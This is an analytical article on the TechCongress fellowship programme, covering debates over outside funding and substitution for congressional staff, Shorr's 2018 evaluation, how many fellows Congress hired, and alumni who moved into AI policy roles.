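Anna Lenhart, a former TechCongress fellow, cites the House antitrust investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook as one example of what committee staff can do. The investigation lasted 16 months and collected nearly 1.3 million documents. In an interview that TechCongress published, she recalled that she worked on it during her fellowship, though she had arrived expecting to work on algorithms. She could contribute because a committee team was already doing the work, so the investigation supports the case for both permanent staff and fellows.

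The cuts came 20 years before TechCongress existed, and fellowships did not cause them. The objection is that fellowships make the cuts easier for Congress to tolerate. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds lasting expertise. Kosar has since told Transformer that fellowships are broadly positive, but he still asks why Congress does not hire these people itself.

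TechCongress's ban on consecutive fellows does not solve this, because an office can turn to another programme. Rounds had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in 2023, and a TechCongress fellow working on AI and science policy in 2025. An office can therefore get free technical help for years without creating a post.

Congress fails to hire more for political reasons than for lack of money. Its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science and technology until Congress closed it in 1995, cost $22 million a year at the end. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost about $100 million, which is trivial in the federal budget. But voters tend to think Congress has too many staff already, so few politicians want to argue for more, and privately funded fellows make it easier for them to avoid that argument.

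Supporters believe fellowships instead create demand for permanent posts. TechCongress says its 2020 digital service fellowship showed the need for a permanent service, which the House then created and paid for. Offices in both parties have also hired fellows. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists one who became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, covering AI and export controls. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, and blamed tight staff budgets. If he is right, offices already want technologists, and another free fellow will not increase their budgets for hiring them.

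Congress has started to pay for some expertise. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. A new bipartisan bill would revive the Office of Technology Assessment (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Yet after a decade of TechCongress fellowships, no House member appeared to employ anyone solely to work on AI, and Representative Nathaniel Moran was recruiting for what looked like the first such job (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*). Employing someone solely for AI is a demanding standard, since most congressional staff cover several subjects.

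The two objections call for different remedies. People worried about influence may want fellows to leave after their year, and the Washington Examiner treated permanent jobs for Horizon fellows as a sign that Horizon's influence lasts. Those worried about substitution want Congress to hire the fellows. Once Congress pays their salaries, the funder no longer has financial leverage over them, but it may already have influenced which candidates were available.

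The disagreement is about two factual questions: whether funders shape what fellows do in Congress, and whether fellowships lead to permanent posts that Congress would not otherwise have created.

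## What the fellows did and where they went next

In spring 2018, the evaluator David Shorr interviewed ten of TechCongress's early fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) is the only known evaluation of the programme. It covers the first three classes, the largest of which had six fellows, so it describes a much smaller operation than the one Ford funded in 2023.

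### What fellows did in their host offices

Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies. Six had helped staff hearings, and five had used meetings with visitors to the office. Only two had worked on bills. But half the fellows were only in their third month, so these figures probably understate how much legislation a fellow works on in a full year.

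Letters are fairly easy to learn to write and can get quick results. One fellow said they "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do". Another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

Fellows and supervisors agreed that technologists were especially useful in private meetings with lobbyists, where they could tell whether the lobbyists' technical claims were true. Interviewees in Ford's 2013 study had thought Congress lacked a similar ability. One fellow also cold-called other members' offices to talk them out of technology proposals that the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes succeeded, so an outside-funded fellow can affect policy beyond the host office.

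One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist", and thought that breaking a problem into manageable pieces was more useful than deep expertise. Shorr replied that too few technologists had such experience to fill a programme. The fellow's remark still weakens Ford's case a little, because it suggests that a good advocate with no engineering background might have done as well.

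Supervisors were enthusiastic about the TechCongress fellows. One rated them above some fellows from the Robert Wood Johnson programme, Moore's original model, who tended to watch instead of taking part. Another said that AAAS fellows found it harder to work outside their research specialties.

The evaluation is good evidence of how fellows spent their time, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference they made, and it can't show whether Congress made better decisions because of them. Shorr designed it around questions that Moore wanted answered, and wrote that it "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness". Suggestions about how TechCongress runs the programme went into a separate, confidential report. All seven supervisors had chosen to host a fellow, and Shorr interviewed nobody from an office that had turned one down.

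### How many fellows Congress hired

By the time of Shorr's interviews, Senator Ron Wyden had hired Chris Soghoian and Senator Brian Schatz had hired Sunmin Kim. They were two of the five interviewees who had finished their fellowships. When an office hires its fellow, that is stronger evidence of the fellow's value than praise, because the office has to pay the salary from a limited budget.

In December 2025, TechCongress counted 30 earlier fellows who had taken full-time jobs in Congress and announced five more from that year's class of 14 (TechCongress, 2025).

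| Class | Fellows placed | Hired by Congress | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2024 | 116 | 30 | 26% |
| 2025 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| All classes to 2025 | 130 | 35 | 27% |

The total number of fellows had reached 146 by August 2026, according to McCourt School of Public Policy's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* (2026). The extra 16 match the size of the 2026 class, whose fellowships had not yet ended, so they should not count toward the hiring rate. The overall rate of 27% is a little below the "just under a third" that Moore gave Politico in 2023. The 2025 class had a higher rate, but one fewer hire would have lowered it to 29%.

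These figures don't show how many alumni still work in Congress. TechCongress says that 30 fellows had moved into staff jobs, which could include people who later left. It says elsewhere that 35 alumni are "serving as staffers". It names only the five new hires and doesn't say how long anyone stayed. If Moore is right that a technologist becomes far more productive after several years, how long alumni stay matters as much as how many are hired.

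The total also grew very slowly for two years. Moore told Siegel Family Endowment in autumn 2023 that just under 30 technologists were on staff thanks to TechCongress, and the total was only 30 before the five 2025 fellows joined. Congress may have hired very few fellows from the 2023 and 2024 classes, enough older alumni may have left to offset the new hires, or the two figures may count different things.

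The 35 alumni are 58% of Moore's goal of about 60 technologists on staff by 2026. TechCongress alumni will almost certainly fall short of 60 this year, since there would be only 51 even if Congress hired all 16 of the 2026 fellows and nobody left. However, Moore's goal could also include any other technologists in Congress who never held a fellowship.

TechCongress also reports that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. With 130 fellows, that would be at least 87 people, at least 52 of them outside Congress. TechCongress does not define the public sector or say which fellows it counts. Julie Lin, a 2022 fellow and former Microsoft hardware engineer, told TechCongress in an interview that she has since advised nonprofits and foundations on technology policy. Ford would class that work as public interest technology, but it isn't government work.

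### Fellows who went into AI policy

Anita Rao is the clearest example of a fellow who moved into a government job on AI. She was a software engineer at the chip company Qualcomm before becoming a fellow with Senator John Hickenlooper in 2023. That autumn, according to his office, Hickenlooper chaired two hearings on AI, one about transparency for consumers and the other about its effects on work. Rao assisted him at a hearing on AI regulation.

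By June 2026, Rao was a senior policy adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *Anita Rao*. Part of her work there is on how to measure the performance of AI systems once organisations are using them. Rao already had a master's degree in machine learning and might have entered government without TechCongress, but the fellowship gave her policy experience that an engineering job would not have.

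Victoria Houed worked for Speaker Nancy Pelosi on broadband, disinformation and antitrust during the pandemic. Houed then managed science and technology policy funding at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy that also helped pay for TechCongress's digital service fellowship. Her last known government post was director of AI policy and strategy at the Commerce Department, which she held by 2024, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *New Georgetown visiting fellows program welcomes experts in tech governance* (2024).

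B Cavello worked for Wyden in 2021 on algorithmic accountability, the effort to make companies check automated decisions for errors and bias. Wyden had introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, so Cavello was helping with an idea the office already had. Cavello was still teaching new fellows about the work in January 2026.

Other fellows have worked on AI during their placements. Jason Liang, for example, says in *Meet the January 2024 Fellows* that he joined Representative Don Beyer's office in 2024 to cover AI in cybersecurity, employment, ethics and data privacy.

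Three of the five fellows hired in 2025 took jobs closely connected to AI:

- Connor Sandagata advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres.
- Ilona Bodnar is a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, covering AI, quantum technology, government technology purchases and cybersecurity.
- Rahul Hebbar works for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on export controls for emerging technology and on global technical standards.

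The two committee jobs may matter most because a committee expert can influence many offices. Irwin explains that committee staff brief members on technical questions, and personal staff then adapt the advice to each member's priorities.

But permanent jobs in Congress are not very secure. Lummis and Representative Jan Schakowsky, who hired another of the five, chose not to run again in 2026. Hebbar was a fellow with the Republican majority on Foreign Affairs, and Democrats won both houses in November 2026. The majority party hires most committee experts, so many Republican committee staff will need new jobs in January. The 2025 hires may find other jobs in Congress, but some could leave after little more than a year.

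### Changes in federal agencies since January 2025

Technologists who would rather work for an agency than for Congress now have different employers to choose from. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service as part of his campaign to cut government. That March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies.

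The government has since started recruiting again. Its new Tech Force, which hires engineers for two-year terms, had 500 of them by November 2026, about half its initial goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). The U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). Agencies pay these recruits themselves but, like Congress, have difficulty keeping them. A new House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026).

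### Whether fellows improved hearings

Moore argues that technologists have made hearings more thoughtful and more frequent. Fellows took part in the later hearings he praises. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to organise the 2023 hearing with OpenAI's chief executive and managing an investigation into the Facebook whistleblower's allegations.

Fellows were also working in Congress during the much-criticised Zuckerberg hearings in 2018. One told Shorr that their host office had questioned Zuckerberg well but was "an outlier". If that is right, a fellow can improve one member's questions without much improving the hearing as a whole. However, the fellow was judging their own office.

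The rise in the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology hearings, from four to eleven, is harder to attribute to fellows. ChatGPT had arrived, and control of the committee had passed from Republicans to Democrats between the two periods, which matters because the chair largely decides what hearings to hold.

A better test would compare committees with fellows to committees without them. Even this would be difficult, because fellows tend to go where there is already technology work to do. Seven of the ten placements in Shorr's sample resulted from a member's committee assignments or a committee's subject area.

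TechCongress also makes larger claims about legislation. It credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. In New America's *22*, Moore credits fellows with writing the technology provisions in the pandemic relief packages. Fellows may well have done important work on these laws, but many members and staff shape any major law, and TechCongress does not explain what would have been different without its fellows.

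### The House Digital Service

The strongest case for a lasting effect on Congress is the House Digital Service, a team that helps House offices use better technology. It followed TechCongress's 2020 digital service fellowship, and according to Moore's biography at Georgetown, Congress created the permanent service "as a result". *The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report* (Bogan, Prokop and colleagues, 2022) lists Ford as one of five philanthropies that paid for the fellowship.

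The idea of a digital service was older than the fellowship. Bogan and colleagues, who were the fellows, credit it to earlier work by several people, including Steve Dwyer, an aide to the House Democratic leader Steny Hoyer. In March 2019, 15 months before the fellows arrived, Hoyer announced that he and his Republican counterpart, Kevin McCarthy, were committed to creating one.

Four fellows worked with House support offices on electronic bill submission, digital signatures and software for handling constituents' requests. Derek Kilmer, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, later said in the committee's *Congress and Technology* (2022) that these "small wins" led to the permanent digital service. Kilmer knew the project well, but his committee had hosted the fellows and could share the credit. He also said the committee had recommended a task force on a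 digital service before the fellows came.

The fellows probably helped to turn an existing commitment into a working service. Almost three years passed between Hoyer's announcement and the House's announcement of the new team in January 2022, so support from both parties' leaders had not been enough to create the team quickly. The fellowship gave House officials a working example during a crisis. The service was still operating in December 2025, when its director described its work on constituent services to a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of House Digital Service Director Ken Ward* (Ward, 2025).

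This is the closest TechCongress has come to the pattern Ford saw in legal aid, where government took over a model that philanthropy had tested. But the digital service helps the House run its own operations, whereas most TechCongress fellows give members independent advice on AI or privacy bills. The House also planned to staff this permanent service with temporary fellows from agencies and companies, according to Government Executive's *The Hill Gets Serious About Digital Services* (2022).

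### What Congress might have done without the fellows

Some host offices would have found technical help elsewhere. They could have taken fellows from Horizon or AAAS, or asked the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, which took on some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. These two agencies do not fully replace a fellow, who works for one office and can help it decide what to ask. One of the fellows Shorr interviewed spent much of the year commissioning studies from research services like these.

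Some of the 35 hires might also have happened without TechCongress, perhaps with different people in the jobs. A supervisor told Shorr in 2018 that members of Congress would hire technologists as technology received more media coverage, because politicians follow the news. AI has since received a great deal of coverage.

The most useful comparison would be between offices that hosted a fellow and offices that wanted one but did not get one. TechCongress could also follow applicants who narrowly missed selection to see how many entered government another way. No published study has made either comparison.

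Some former host offices want Congress to build its own expertise. Beyer and Representative Mark Takano, who have both hosted fellows, are among the five sponsors of the October 2026 bill to revive the technology assessment office. They may have wanted fellows because they were already interested in technology. According to Will, the new office would answer questions within two weeks and could employ scientists and engineers on leave from other jobs for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million, far below Zach Graves's estimate of $100 million.

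In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced an AI job on his personal staff, apparently the first of its kind in a House member's office. The job would be a more direct sign that members are willing to pay for expertise. Moran plans to add the person for the Congress that begins in January 2027, alongside the legislative staffer who already covers AI. He has introduced a bill to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, but he does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation. He has more reason to hire his own specialist because he cannot rely on those committees' staff.

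Moran's decision fits the general hope behind TechCongress that members will come to see technical advice as worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that hosting a free fellow persuades offices to create jobs, because Moran is not on TechCongress's undated list of members who have hosted one. The job may also not be permanent, since his office is advertising it as a paid "Artificial Intelligence Policy Fellow", according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.
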